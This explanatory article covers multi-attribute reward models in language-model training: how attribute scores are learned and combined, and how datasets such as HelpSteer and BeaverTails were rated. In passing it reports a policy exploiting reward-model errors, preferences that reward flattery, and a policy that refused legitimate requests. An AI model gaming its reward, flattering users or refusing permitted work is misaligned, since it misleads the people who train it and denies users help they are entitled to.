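# Multi-attribute reward models: separate scores for helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and safety, and how they are combined

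## What is a multi-attribute reward model, and why split one score into several?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number for how good the answer is. Developers use that number as a stand-in for human judgment when they train a language model, since people cannot rate every answer the model produces during training. A multi-attribute reward model outputs several numbers for the same answer, each scoring one attribute, such as helpfulness, correctness, verbosity or safety. Training usually still needs a single number, so developers have to combine the scores, and how they do this determines how much loss in safety a gain in helpfulness can offset.

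Reward models became widely known through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the first ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats RLHF as one part of a longer process called post-training. Other parts teach the model to follow instructions, or reward it for solving problems whose answers a program can check. RLHF is used for preferences that can't be checked this way and that people find hard to put into words, such as those about tone and style.

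### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard recipe has three steps, and most later work follows the version in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT. First, people write good answers to a set of prompts, and a pretrained language model learns to imitate them. Second, that model produces several answers to each prompt, and people rank them. OpenAI's labelers, about 40 contractors, ranked four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine gives 36 pairwise preferences, each a judgment that one of two answers is better, and the reward model learns from these pairs. Third, the language model, now called the policy, answers new prompts. The reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. People don't label answers in this step, so the policy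 also learns from the reward model's mistakes.

A formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model, connects the scores to the human choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Lambert points out that only the difference matters, because adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. A score of 7 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another score.

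Training minimizes −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the human comparisons. The loss is about 0.05 when the reward model scores the chosen answer three points above the rejected one, so the training step changes little. If the chosen answer is three points below, the loss is about 3.05, and the step raises its score relative to the rejected answer's.

The policy is then trained to maximize

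$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy and π_start the model from the first step. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and β sets its strength. It is there because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and a policy that chases the score without restraint tends to find the places where the approximation fails.

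### What a single score hides

A pairwise preference records which answer won, but not why. An answer may win because it is, for example, more truthful, more cautious, more polite, shorter, or closer to what the annotator expected (Zhou, Chen and He, 2026, *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*). A reward model with a single score combines all of these reasons into one number.

A worse problem arises when different raters apply different criteria. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, its term for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. Its main example is HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which raters compared answers for helpfulness in one part and harmlessness in another. Developers commonly pool the two parts. The paper proves that, given unlimited data and randomly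 drawn pairs, Bradley-Terry training on such a pool ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count, which scores each answer by its average probability of beating the alternatives.

Suppose 60% of the comparisons come from raters judging helpfulness and 40% from raters judging harmlessness, and a dangerous question has three possible answers: full instructions, a partial answer and a refusal. The helpfulness raters prefer them in that order and the harmlessness raters in the reverse order. The full instructions then win 60% of their comparisons, the partial answer averages 50%, and the refusal wins 40%, so the reward model learns to rank the full instructions first. If the two shares were swapped, the refusal would come first. The ranking depends on the share of comparisons from each group and ignores how much harm the instructions could do, so the data mix sets the trade-off between helpfulness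 and safety without anyone having specified it.

Instructions to raters can also hide a value judgment in a single score. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI's labelers put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". The paper says that doing otherwise in training would have required difficult design decisions, which may have been a good practical reason for the difference. But the priority that went into the reward model is still a value judgment, and we know about it only because OpenAI published it, since nobody could recover it from the scores.

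### From several scores to one number

Inside, a multi-attribute reward model looks much like the ordinary kind. Most of it is a large language model, the backbone, which turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, its internal representation of the text. In an ordinary reward model a small output layer, the head, turns that representation into one score. A multi-attribute model has a head for each attribute, usually all on the same backbone. Some designs use a separate model for each attribute instead, which costs more but leaves the rest of the pipeline unchanged:

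prompt and answer → backbone → one head per attribute → a vector of scores → combining step → one number

Combining the attribute scores into one is called scalarization. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) defines a scalarization function as one that projects a value with several components onto a single number. The usual choice is a weighted sum, which multiplies each attribute's score by a weight and adds up the results. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) describes this as the dominant practical workaround, since in general no single policy maximizes every reward at once.

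Changing the weights can change which of two answers to the same prompt wins, even when their attribute scores stay the same. For example, answer A scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and answer B scores 0.6 and 0.8. With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, A gets 0.63 + 0.09 = 0.72 and B gets 0.42 + 0.24 = 0.66, so A wins. With equal weights, B wins by 0.70 to 0.60.

An attribute's contribution to a comparison of two answers is its weight times the difference between their scores on that attribute. It measures how much the attribute affected which answer won.

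| Weights (helpfulness / safety) | Score of A | Score of B | Contribution of helpfulness (A minus B) | Contribution of safety (A minus B) | Margin for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.66 | +0.21 | −0.15 | +0.06 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.15 | −0.25 | −0.10 |

If the weights add up to 1, A wins when helpfulness has a weight above 0.625, and B wins when the weight is below that. Lowering the weight slightly, from 0.65 to 0.60, therefore reverses the result for this pair.

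Contributions are a better guide than weights alone, because a weight means little without the scale of the score it multiplies. If the helpfulness head kept a scale of 0 to 4 while safety ran from 0 to 1, equal weights would give A 1.95 and B 1.60, so A would win after all. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* counts this sensitivity to scale among the main faults of weighted sums. Contribution is defined on the difference between two answers because adding a constant to an attribute's scores changes its share of a single answer's total but not the difference between answers. Under the 0.7/0.3 weights, helpfulness supplies 0.63 of A's 0.72, or 88%. If every safety score rose by 1, that share would fall to 62%, but A would still beat B by exactly 0.06.

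A weighted sum also lets a high score on one attribute make up for a low score on another. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, A would beat B even if A's safety score were zero. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects that a gain in helpfulness should not offset a breach of safety, law or privacy. Zhou and colleagues are more permissive. They accept a single combined score where the objectives are measurable, comparable with each other, stable across situations and legitimately open to trade-offs, but they think many conversations with an AI system fail that test. One alternative is to score each answer by its worst attribute, which gives A 0.3 and B 0.6. This needs no weights, but it still relies on the value judgment that the weakest attribute should decide.

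### Three reasons for splitting the score

Researchers defend the extra machinery on three grounds: a richer training signal, control over the result, and the ability to inspect it.

One argument for splitting the score is that pairwise preferences discard useful training signal. In *HelpSteer*, which introduced a dataset of answers that people rated separately on five attributes, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) complain that preference datasets do not specify what makes one answer more helpful than another. A model trained on them can learn incidental patterns in the data, such as a preference for long answers. Pairwise labels also omit the strength of a preference. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, which introduced the reward model ArmoRM, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note that developers often start with ratings on a scale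 and then reduce them to pairs. Two answers rated 1 and 5 then produce the same label as two rated 2 and 3. Regression on the original ratings keeps the difference.

Narrower questions may also be easier to learn. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) trained a separate preference model for each of a dozen or so principles, such as factuality, toxicity and sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing too readily). He hypothesized that each model would do better on one well-defined question than a single model would on all of them together. A comparison in *Pragma-VL* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, offers some support for this. Its reward model has one head for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and these feed a final head that predicts the combined score. A policy trained against a single-head reward model instead gave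 stock refusals to legitimate requests as well as harmful ones. However, this was one experiment on one backbone, and the two designs differ in the combining head as well as the split.

Williams acknowledges that any weighted sum of rewards is just another reward, so a single score could in principle represent everything the sum can. He defends separate scores on practical grounds, because people find it easier to specify the parts than the whole. This seems right, and it means the case for a better training signal has to rest on experiments.

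Control is the more straightforward benefit, since a developer can change the weights without collecting new ratings or retraining the reward model. Williams's experiments used regression on human preference data to set the weights, and sycophancy was the only principle to receive a negative weight. The answers people preferred were more sycophantic than those they rejected. A single-score model trained on the same data would presumably have learned this preference without anyone noticing. With separate scores, a developer can set the weight to zero or make it positive. Doing so slightly lowered the match with the dataset, as expected if the dataset rewards flattery. Changing the weights re-ranks answers immediately, but a policy already trained on the old weights behaves the same way until it is trained again.

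Of the reasons to split a score, inspection matters most to people outside the developer. Wang and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical reward model that gives an answer a high score, 40% of it for helpfulness and 60% for length. Anyone who sees that breakdown can tell that the model favours long answers. If the model is also adjustable, a developer can base the score entirely on helpfulness. In a companion post, Wang, Xiong and colleagues call such a model "debuggable", and their sample code checks that ArmoRM's final score is the sum of each attribute's score times its coefficient.

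Real cases will be messier than this example. Percentages work only when every attribute shifts the result in the same direction, and in the example of A and B the attributes shift it in opposite directions. The proposed fix also assumes that the helpfulness score doesn't itself reward length. If raters mistook long answers for helpful ones, removing the length score leaves that bias in the helpfulness score.

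Even so, separate scores make a decision easier to criticize than a single total does. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of asking why a robot ran into a vase. A system with a single reward can only report that swerving would have lowered its value by 3.451. A system with separate objectives can report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5%. The owner can then object that the robot overestimated the danger to the dog, which would be an error in a score, or that saving the vase was worth a 0.5% risk of a harmless bump, which would be an error in the weights.

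### Who sets the weights, and can an outsider check them?

Separate scores make the second kind of disagreement possible, but someone or something still has to choose between A and B. As Zhou and colleagues put it, a vector of scores alone does not specify what should be done.

Sometimes an engineer writes the weights by hand. Hayes and colleagues think this is the wrong place to make the decision, because the engineer has to guess both what the people affected would want and how the trained system will respond to the weights. But handwritten weights are easy to publish and argue about. Williams's weights came from a regression on human choices. In ArmoRM, a small network called a gate learns from pairwise preferences and produces new weights for every prompt. An outsider with access to the model can print those weights too, but no person chose them. To find out why safety counted for little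 on a particular prompt, the outsider would have to examine the training pairs and the people or models that labelled them. The single score's value judgment was hidden in the same sort of data, so it is less clear than the arithmetic of A and B suggests whether the gate makes that judgment easier to see.

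## Where do the attribute ratings come from, and how distinct are they?

Each head in a multi-attribute reward model learns from ratings that people or another language model gave to sample answers. If two attributes received nearly the same ratings, their heads can learn little about the difference between them. The first step in checking whether a model's scores are distinct is therefore to examine the ratings it was trained on.

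### Five ratings for each answer

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are a useful case because the company published both the ratings and its instructions to the raters. For the first dataset, in 2023, Wang and colleagues gathered 10,459 prompts, many of which asked for work on a supplied text, such as a summary or a rewrite. An in-house language model wrote four answers to each prompt, and 37,120 answers remained after quality checks. About 200 US-based raters scored them after training that ended with a test on 35 answers. Each answer received absolute ratings from one rater, on a scale of 0 to 4 for each of five attributes. The team chose absolute ratings over comparisons because the number of possible comparisons grows much faster than the number of answers.

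| Attribute | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Misses the essence of what the user wanted | Fully in the spirit of the request |
| Correctness | All wrong, or the task not attempted | Accurate, with no necessary detail missing |
| Coherence | Incomprehensible | Clear and self-consistent throughout |
| Complexity | Easy for a child to understand | Needs an expert to write it |
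| Verbosity | As short as possible | Long, wordy or very detailed for what the user asked |

The scales for helpfulness, correctness and coherence run from bad to good. Complexity and verbosity only describe the answer, so a 4 is not better than a 0. None of the five attributes is safety, which Wang and colleagues treat as a separate goal that other researchers had already defined well. They set out to do the same for helpfulness. A reward model trained only on these ratings therefore has no safety score for a developer to weight.

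Correctness also includes completeness, since the guidelines require a correct answer to cover everything the prompt asked for. In one example for raters, the prompt asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light, and the first answer only copies the passage's opening sentence. Although everything in that answer comes from the passage, it gets 1 for correctness and 0 for helpfulness, compared with 4 for coherence. Correctness and helpfulness overlap somewhat by definition, because an answer that leaves out half the task loses points on both.

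The ratings clearly overlap. Wang and colleagues used a linear regression to predict each answer's helpfulness from its other four ratings, which together explained 73.0% of the variance. They present this as a comprehensive account of what makes an answer helpful, but correctness alone explains 72.7% (the square of its 0.8525 correlation with helpfulness), so coherence, complexity and verbosity together add only about 0.3 percentage points. They report that each attribute makes a statistically significant contribution, but with 37,120 answers even a tiny effect can be significant.

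### How far raters agree

HelpSteer used one rater per answer, so its data can't show whether a second rater would have given the same scores. For its successor, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), at least three raters from a pool of about 1,000 in the US scored each answer. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more raters scored the answer. The team kept the three sets of ratings that agreed most, and dropped the prompt if those still differed by more than two points on helpfulness. The contractor, Scale AI, also removed ratings from people who consistently disagreed with others. Filtering removed about half of all annotations and left 21,362 answers to 10,681 prompts.

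The team measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

D_observed is the average squared difference between two raters' scores for the same answer. D_chance is the same average if their scores were paired at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Squaring makes a disagreement between 0 and 4 count 16 times as much as one between 0 and 1.

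| Attribute | Kappa, first ratings | Kappa, before the last filter | Kappa, final | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 1 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.236 | 0.181 |
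| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.256 | 0.060 |

Kappa depends on how much the answers differ as well as on how much the raters disagree, so the low figure for coherence doesn't necessarily mean that raters disagreed more about it. Suppose two raters' scores have an average squared difference of 0.5 on both helpfulness and coherence. If helpfulness scores are spread widely, randomly paired scores might have an average squared difference of 3.0, and kappa is 1 − 0.5/3.0 = 0.83. If nearly every answer gets 3 or 4 for coherence, the random-pairing figure might be only 0.8, and kappa falls to 0.38. HelpSteer2 is close to the second case, with an average coherence score of 3.64 out of 4. Its coherence ratings still hold little information about which answers are more coherent, but that may be because most of the answers were about equally coherent.

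The last filter, which removed prompts where raters disagreed about helpfulness, raised the kappa for helpfulness by 0.085. It raised the kappa for correctness by almost as much, 0.078, but those for complexity and verbosity by only about 0.01. This suggests that when raters disagreed strongly about whether an answer was helpful, they usually disagreed about whether it was correct too.

### Why do helpfulness and correctness nearly coincide?

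A correlation of 0.943 means that an answer's helpfulness score can be predicted from its correctness score with little error. There are at least three possible explanations: the two attributes really do go together, raters didn't clearly distinguish them, or the dataset happened to contain mostly answers with similar levels of both.

There is a strong case that helpfulness and correctness really go together for many prompts. A user who asks for a fact or a summary gets little from a wrong one, and the guidelines count missing content as a fault in correctness. But the two ratings can differ. In one HelpSteer2 example, a prompt asks for a yes or no, and the answer "No" gets 4 on both attributes. A full sentence with the same meaning also gets 4 for correctness but only 3 for helpfulness, apparently because it is longer than necessary.

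Raters may also blur attributes through a halo effect, in which their overall impression of an answer influences its score on each attribute. A rater who likes an answer may check its facts less carefully. The HelpSteer2 procedure allowed this, since the same person scored every attribute of an answer, and the guidelines list helpfulness first and describe it as an "overall quality rating". The correlations alone can't show how large the effect is. A better test would have different people score different attributes of the same answer. Any correlation due to a halo effect would then shrink, because one rater's impression can't affect another's scores, but correlation due to a real link between the attributes would remain.

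Wang and colleagues think the choice of answers best explains the change between the two datasets. HelpSteer's answers all came from one model, while HelpSteer2's came mostly from several stronger ones, and people wrote 5.9% of them. They reason that because nearly all of the newer answers were coherent, helpfulness depended more on factual accuracy.

A rough calculation supports part of this. Correlations tend to rise when scores are more spread out, and the standard deviation of correctness went up from 0.99 to 1.27. The standard correction for a change in spread is

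$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

where r is the old correlation and u is the new standard deviation divided by the old one. It predicts a rise from 0.853 to about 0.90, roughly half of the actual rise. Combining three raters' scores, which cancels some random error, could account for some of the rest. For coherence, whose scores became less spread out, the formula predicts a fall from 0.635 to 0.57, again about half of the actual change. So a halo effect isn't needed to explain why the figures moved, although it may have raised the correlations in both datasets.

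Verbosity is different because its smaller spread would lower its correlation with helpfulness only to about 0.21, but the correlation fell to 0.060. Wang and colleagues conclude that length had less influence on raters the second time. They welcome this because a reward model trained on the data would be less likely to favour long answers. They may be right, but the average length of the answers had also tripled, from 497 to 1,493 characters. Extra length often supplies something missing from a very short answer, but is less likely to do so when answers are already long. Correlation also detects only straight-line relationships, so if raters disliked both very short and very long answers, the two effects could cancel out.

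The close match between helpfulness and correctness scores is the more serious problem for someone trying to check a reward model from outside. When two scores are nearly the same, moving weight from one to the other rarely changes which answer scores higher overall. A developer could publish a high weight for correctness even if the model rewards accuracy little more than it would with the same weight on helpfulness.

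### Ratings from GPT-4, and a separate label for safety

Human raters are slow and expensive, so some researchers have a language model do the rating. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 255,864 answers to 63,967 prompts from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Honesty here means expressing uncertainty when the model doesn't know something, so an answer can be true but overconfident. The researchers split the rating this way to make each judgment less ambiguous. They also gave GPT-4 a written description of each score, had it explain its ratings, and showed it all four answers to a prompt together so that it would apply the same standard to each.

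To test whether separate ratings help, Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the average of the four ratings and another on a single overall rating from GPT-4, with the same additional data from other sources. Averaged over four sets of human preferences, the model trained on the average rating picked the preferred answer 71.0% of the time, compared with 69.9% for the other model. The gap was wider on WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of answers to questions, at 65.2% against 62.0%. However, GPT-4 saw the answers together when it rated the attributes but one at a time when it gave the overall ratings, and Cui and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the difference. Averaging is also a choice of weights, since it counts all four attributes equally.

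Wang and colleagues on the HelpSteer team wrote in 2023 that they found GPT-4's ratings hard to trust, especially when people hadn't checked them. They also worried that OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its output to build competing models, would stop others from using the data freely.

UltraFeedback has no attribute for safety either. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) made safety central. A small language model, Alpaca-7B, answered prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers. Raters checked each prompt and answer together against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm, and labelled the pair safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. Of 333,963 annotations, 44.64% were safe. In a second stage, raters saw these labels and ranked the answers to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

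The raters agreed on the safe/unsafe label 81.68% of the time, but on only 62.39% of helpfulness comparisons and 60.91% of harmlessness comparisons. These percentages include chance agreement, which kappa corrects for. Two people guessing "safe" 45% of the time would agree on about 51% of labels, so the kappa for the label is about 0.63. Random guesses would agree on about half of the comparisons, so kappa is below 0.25 for both rankings. The low figure for harmlessness is surprising, because Ji and colleagues required every safe answer to rank above every unsafe one. Raters seem to have found it much easier to say whether an answer was harmful than which of two answers was worse.

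The two attributes in BeaverTails are more distinct than helpfulness and correctness are in HelpSteer. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, also examined BeaverTails and found that 19% of its harmless conversations were unhelpful. That figure is only a rough guide because it comes from an automatic classifier rather than new human ratings. How distinct the attributes are also depends on the prompts. When requests are designed to provoke harm, the most useful answer is often the most dangerous one, whereas requests for summaries would give raters little reason to separate the two attributes.

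### From scores to comparisons and comments

NVIDIA's later datasets rely less on separate scores. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released pairwise preferences for the HelpSteer2 answers. Raters gave these preferences after scoring each answer on the five attributes. They had to choose the better answer, with no option for a tie, and say whether it was slightly better, better or much better. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale is too coarse to record such differences. The team also tried turning the ratings into preferences by subtracting one answer's score from the other's, but reward models trained on the result did less well.

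The team then moved to written comments. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue that fixed attributes may not be enough, because a low correctness score doesn't show where the mistake is in an answer that may be thousands of words long. More than 7,000 raters in over 80 countries wrote 2 to 10 sentences about each answer, and other people then edited some of the answers to address the comments. The team used this data to train one model to criticize answers and another to revise them. Comments can describe problems that a list of attributes doesn't cover, but developers can't combine them in a weighted sum as they can with scores.

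The companion dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), returned to comparisons. It contains 40,476 pairs of answers on general topics, science, programming and 13 languages other than English, each with a preference and a short reason. The guidelines still ask raters to score the same five attributes, now from 1 to 5, but define helpfulness as an overall rating that takes the others into account. When choosing between answers, raters should consider helpfulness first, then correctness, then coherence. Verbosity and complexity should normally matter only when the answers are otherwise tied, and a rater who sees a tie should slightly prefer the shorter answer.

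These instructions serve part of the purpose of weights in a multi-attribute reward model, but the rater applies them before the data reaches any model. Outsiders can read the rule, which isn't possible with most preference datasets, but it is harder to tell whether raters followed it. Wang and colleagues counted keywords in the written reasons and found words linked to correctness in 49.4% of them, to coherence in 49.5% and to verbosity in 31.2%. The verbosity figure looks high for an attribute that should rarely matter, possibly because its keywords include "detailed" and "thorough", which a rater could also use to praise a complete answer.

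### Value choices made before any weighting

The people who build a dataset make several value judgments before a developer chooses any weights, including which attributes to rate. Open Assistant, an earlier dataset rated by volunteers, included creativity and humor. The HelpSteer team left these out because they suit stories but can do harm in a business setting. They included complexity partly because people tend to trust experts more, which is a reason to value sounding like an expert as well as being right.

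In the HelpSteer datasets, safety is mainly a reason to exclude material. HelpSteer2's raters gave each answer a pass or fail for safety, and a single curse word was enough to fail it. Under the stricter HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines, raters skip any request for unsafe content, even if it is for a novel, and any request for medical, legal or financial advice. These are some of the prompts on which helpfulness and safety are most likely to conflict, so the ratings are of little use for deciding how to weigh one against the other.

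The wording of the guidelines matters just as much, and "helpfulness" is the clearest example. Ji and colleagues describe a user who asks how to make methamphetamine. In BeaverTails, detailed and accurate instructions would count as helpful, and the harm would count only under harmlessness. Under the HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines, an answer that doesn't do what the user asked can still be helpful if the request conflicts with how the developer wants the model to behave and the answer explains why. A refusal could therefore score well for helpfulness in one dataset and badly in the other. A head labelled "helpfulness" could learn either meaning, and the effect of giving it a weight of 0.7 would depend on which one it learned.

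Smaller rating instructions also involve value judgments. For the multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference, raters could assume that users speak English. The guidelines therefore suggest taking off two points for coherence when a Chinese prompt gets an English reply, but four when the reply is in Japanese. The assumption may be fair for the users in this dataset, but it would be a poor one for a service whose users mostly speak only Chinese.

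Ratings may also depend on who gives them. All the raters for HelpSteer were in the United States, and Wang and colleagues warn that people elsewhere may find different things helpful. HelpSteer3-Preference drew on more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions, supplied by two contractors whose ratings differed. Scale AI's raters, who handled the English material, mostly called one answer clearly better, while Translated's raters, who handled the other languages, more often saw only a slight difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the contractors may have trained their raters differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the answers closer in quality.

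The choice of which disagreements to remove is the least visible, and it affects how much the raters appear to agree. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the raw preferences had a kappa of 0.489. Keeping the three closest ratings for each pair, and dropping pairs where even those were far apart, raised it to 0.843. Dropping pairs with no overall winner raised it further to 0.878. Keeping the closest three of five ratings would raise kappa even if all the raters were guessing, so the final figure mostly measures agreement among the ratings that were kept. The same applies to the 0.890 reported for HelpSteer3-Preference, which went through similar filtering.

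There is good reason to filter, because when Wang and colleagues looked at early comments for HelpSteer3, they found that raters whose scores were far from the rest tended to be mistaken. But the HelpSteer2 paper accepts that some disagreement comes from personal preference, and its two-point limit was chosen as a compromise. Wang and colleagues give the example of four raters who score a pair −3, −1, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favour the first answer. The closest three scores are still four points apart, so the pair is dropped. Perhaps someone misread the prompt, or two raters wanted a brief answer and two wanted a thorough one. The filter drops the pair in either case, so the data left to train a reward model doesn't show that people were divided.

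## How are the separate heads trained, and do they make a more accurate reward model?

In a dataset such as HelpSteer2, each answer has one rating per attribute, averaged over the raters whose scores remained after filtering. The heads learn from these ratings to predict ratings for unrated answers. Some supporters of separate heads also expect this training to make the reward model more accurate overall. Much of the evidence comes from the NVIDIA team that published the ratings.

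### Regression on the ratings

The usual method is regression, which trains a model to predict a number. Wang and colleagues built the HelpSteer2 reward models this way:

1. The backbone reads the prompt and the answer as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. The model takes the backbone's final-layer representation of the last token, which marks the end of the answer. A token's representation can draw on every token before it, so this one can reflect the whole text.
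3. A linear layer turns the representation into five numbers, one for each attribute. Each head is just a list of coefficients that multiply the entries of the representation.
4. Training compares the five numbers with the five ratings, and adjusts the heads and the backbone to reduce the squared error.

For M attributes, with f_i as the prediction for attribute i and l_i as its rating, the loss is

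$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \big(f_i(x,y) - l_i\big)^2$$

An answer with ratings of 3, 4, 4, 2 and 2 and predictions of 2.5, 3.0, 3.8, 2.1 and 2.6 adds 0.25 + 1.00 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.36 = 1.66 to the loss. Most of that comes from the one-point error on the second rating, because squaring makes large errors count for more.

Helpfulness and correctness influence training more than the other attributes, even though the formula treats all five equally. A head that has learned only the average rating has an expected squared error equal to the variance of the ratings. In HelpSteer2, the variance is about 1.6 each for helpfulness and correctness, and between 0.4 and 0.6 for each of the other three. When all the heads have learned only the averages, helpfulness and correctness therefore account for about 69% of the loss, so the backbone adapts mostly to these two attributes, whose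 ratings are nearly the same.

The heads affect one another only through the backbone. If a developer freezes the backbone and trains only linear heads, the loss splits into five independent regressions, one per head, and each head learns what it would have learned alone. Any gain in accuracy from using several attributes must then come from combining the scores. If the developer also trains the backbone, the extra ratings could also improve the representation that all the heads use.

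### Comparing scores across prompts

Regression puts each score on the raters' scale, so a helpfulness score of 3 means "mostly helpful" whether the prompt asks for a poem or a tax calculation, as long as raters applied the scale consistently.

Bradley-Terry training doesn't fix scores in this way. It only ever compares two answers to the same prompt, so adding any amount f(x) that depends on the prompt alone makes no difference:

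$$\big(r(x,A) + f(x)\big) - \big(r(x,B) + f(x)\big) = r(x,A) - r(x,B)$$

The offset f(x) can differ between prompts, and nothing in the training data corrects it. As Wang and colleagues point out, an answer that scores 4 on one prompt may therefore be worse than an answer that scores 2 on another. The Bradley-Terry model they later trained for *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on one test, and an answer that scored −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse.

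This matters when scores need to mean the same thing on every prompt, as when a developer wants to discard every training example below a certain quality or apply a rule such as "reject any answer with a correctness score below 2". Choosing between two answers to one prompt doesn't require this, because both scores have the same offset and it cancels. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues more broadly that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, so any transformation that preserves the order will do. The paper also makes a theoretical case for asking raters to compare answers to different prompts, which would fix the offsets relative to one another.

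The argument about order holds for a single score but not for scores that a developer intends to add up, because a weighted sum depends on the size of each difference. In the earlier example, answer A scored 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, answer B scored 0.6 and 0.8, and B won with equal weights. Halving every safety score keeps the order on safety, but A then wins by 0.525 to 0.50. Regression makes the size of each difference meaningful, in units that people can check against the rating guidelines.

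### What did the HelpSteer2 models show?

Wang and colleagues tested their models on RewardBench, whose main part has 2,985 items in four categories. Chat pairs a good answer with a bad one, and Chat-Hard pairs a great answer with a good one. Safety pairs refusals with compliance, and Reasoning pairs correct with incorrect mathematics and code. The overall score is the average of the four categories, and random guessing would score 50%.

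| Backbone and training data | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B, HelpSteer2 | 92.0 | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 |
| Llama 3 70B, HelpSteer2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| Llama 3 70B, Open Assistant | 79.1 | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 |
| Llama 3 70B, HH-RLHF | 73.9 | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3 70B, HelpSteer | 66.1 | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 |

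The 340B model led the RewardBench leaderboard in June 2024. Wang and colleagues attributed this partly to the five graded ratings, which contain more information than a binary preference. They also suggested that a separate verbosity score helps the model distinguish length from quality.

Their own table gives more support to another explanation, data quality. The models trained on HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 had the same 70B backbone and the same five attributes, but the HelpSteer2 model scored 22.7 points higher. HelpSteer was the larger dataset, but HelpSteer2 had more raters per answer, more varied answers and prompts from real users. Data quality clearly mattered a great deal. The table can't show whether the number of heads mattered, because it has no single-head model trained on HelpSteer2.

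HelpSteer2 has no safety attribute, but the 70B model still got 92.8% of the safety items right. Wang and colleagues think that raters may have counted some general safety as part of helpfulness. If so, the helpfulness score partly reflects safety, and an outsider could miss this because none of the five scores is labeled safety.

The headline figures also leave out an optional part of RewardBench, a set of older preference datasets. The 340B model scored 67.4% there, below ArmoRM's 74.3%. Wang and colleagues say that other models had probably been trained on data from the same sources.

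### Five ratings or one?

*HelpSteer2-Preference* made the missing comparison later in 2024. Wang and colleagues had both ratings and pairwise preferences for the same answers, and they trained both kinds of reward model on Llama 3.1 70B. They also trained a regression model on the helpfulness rating alone.

For the Bradley-Terry models they tried three losses. The regular version uses only the direction of each preference. The other two also use its strength, m, which runs from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". With Δ as the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, the losses are

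$$\text{regular: } -\log\sigma(\Delta) \qquad \text{margin: } -\log\sigma(\Delta - m) \qquad \text{scaled: } -m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

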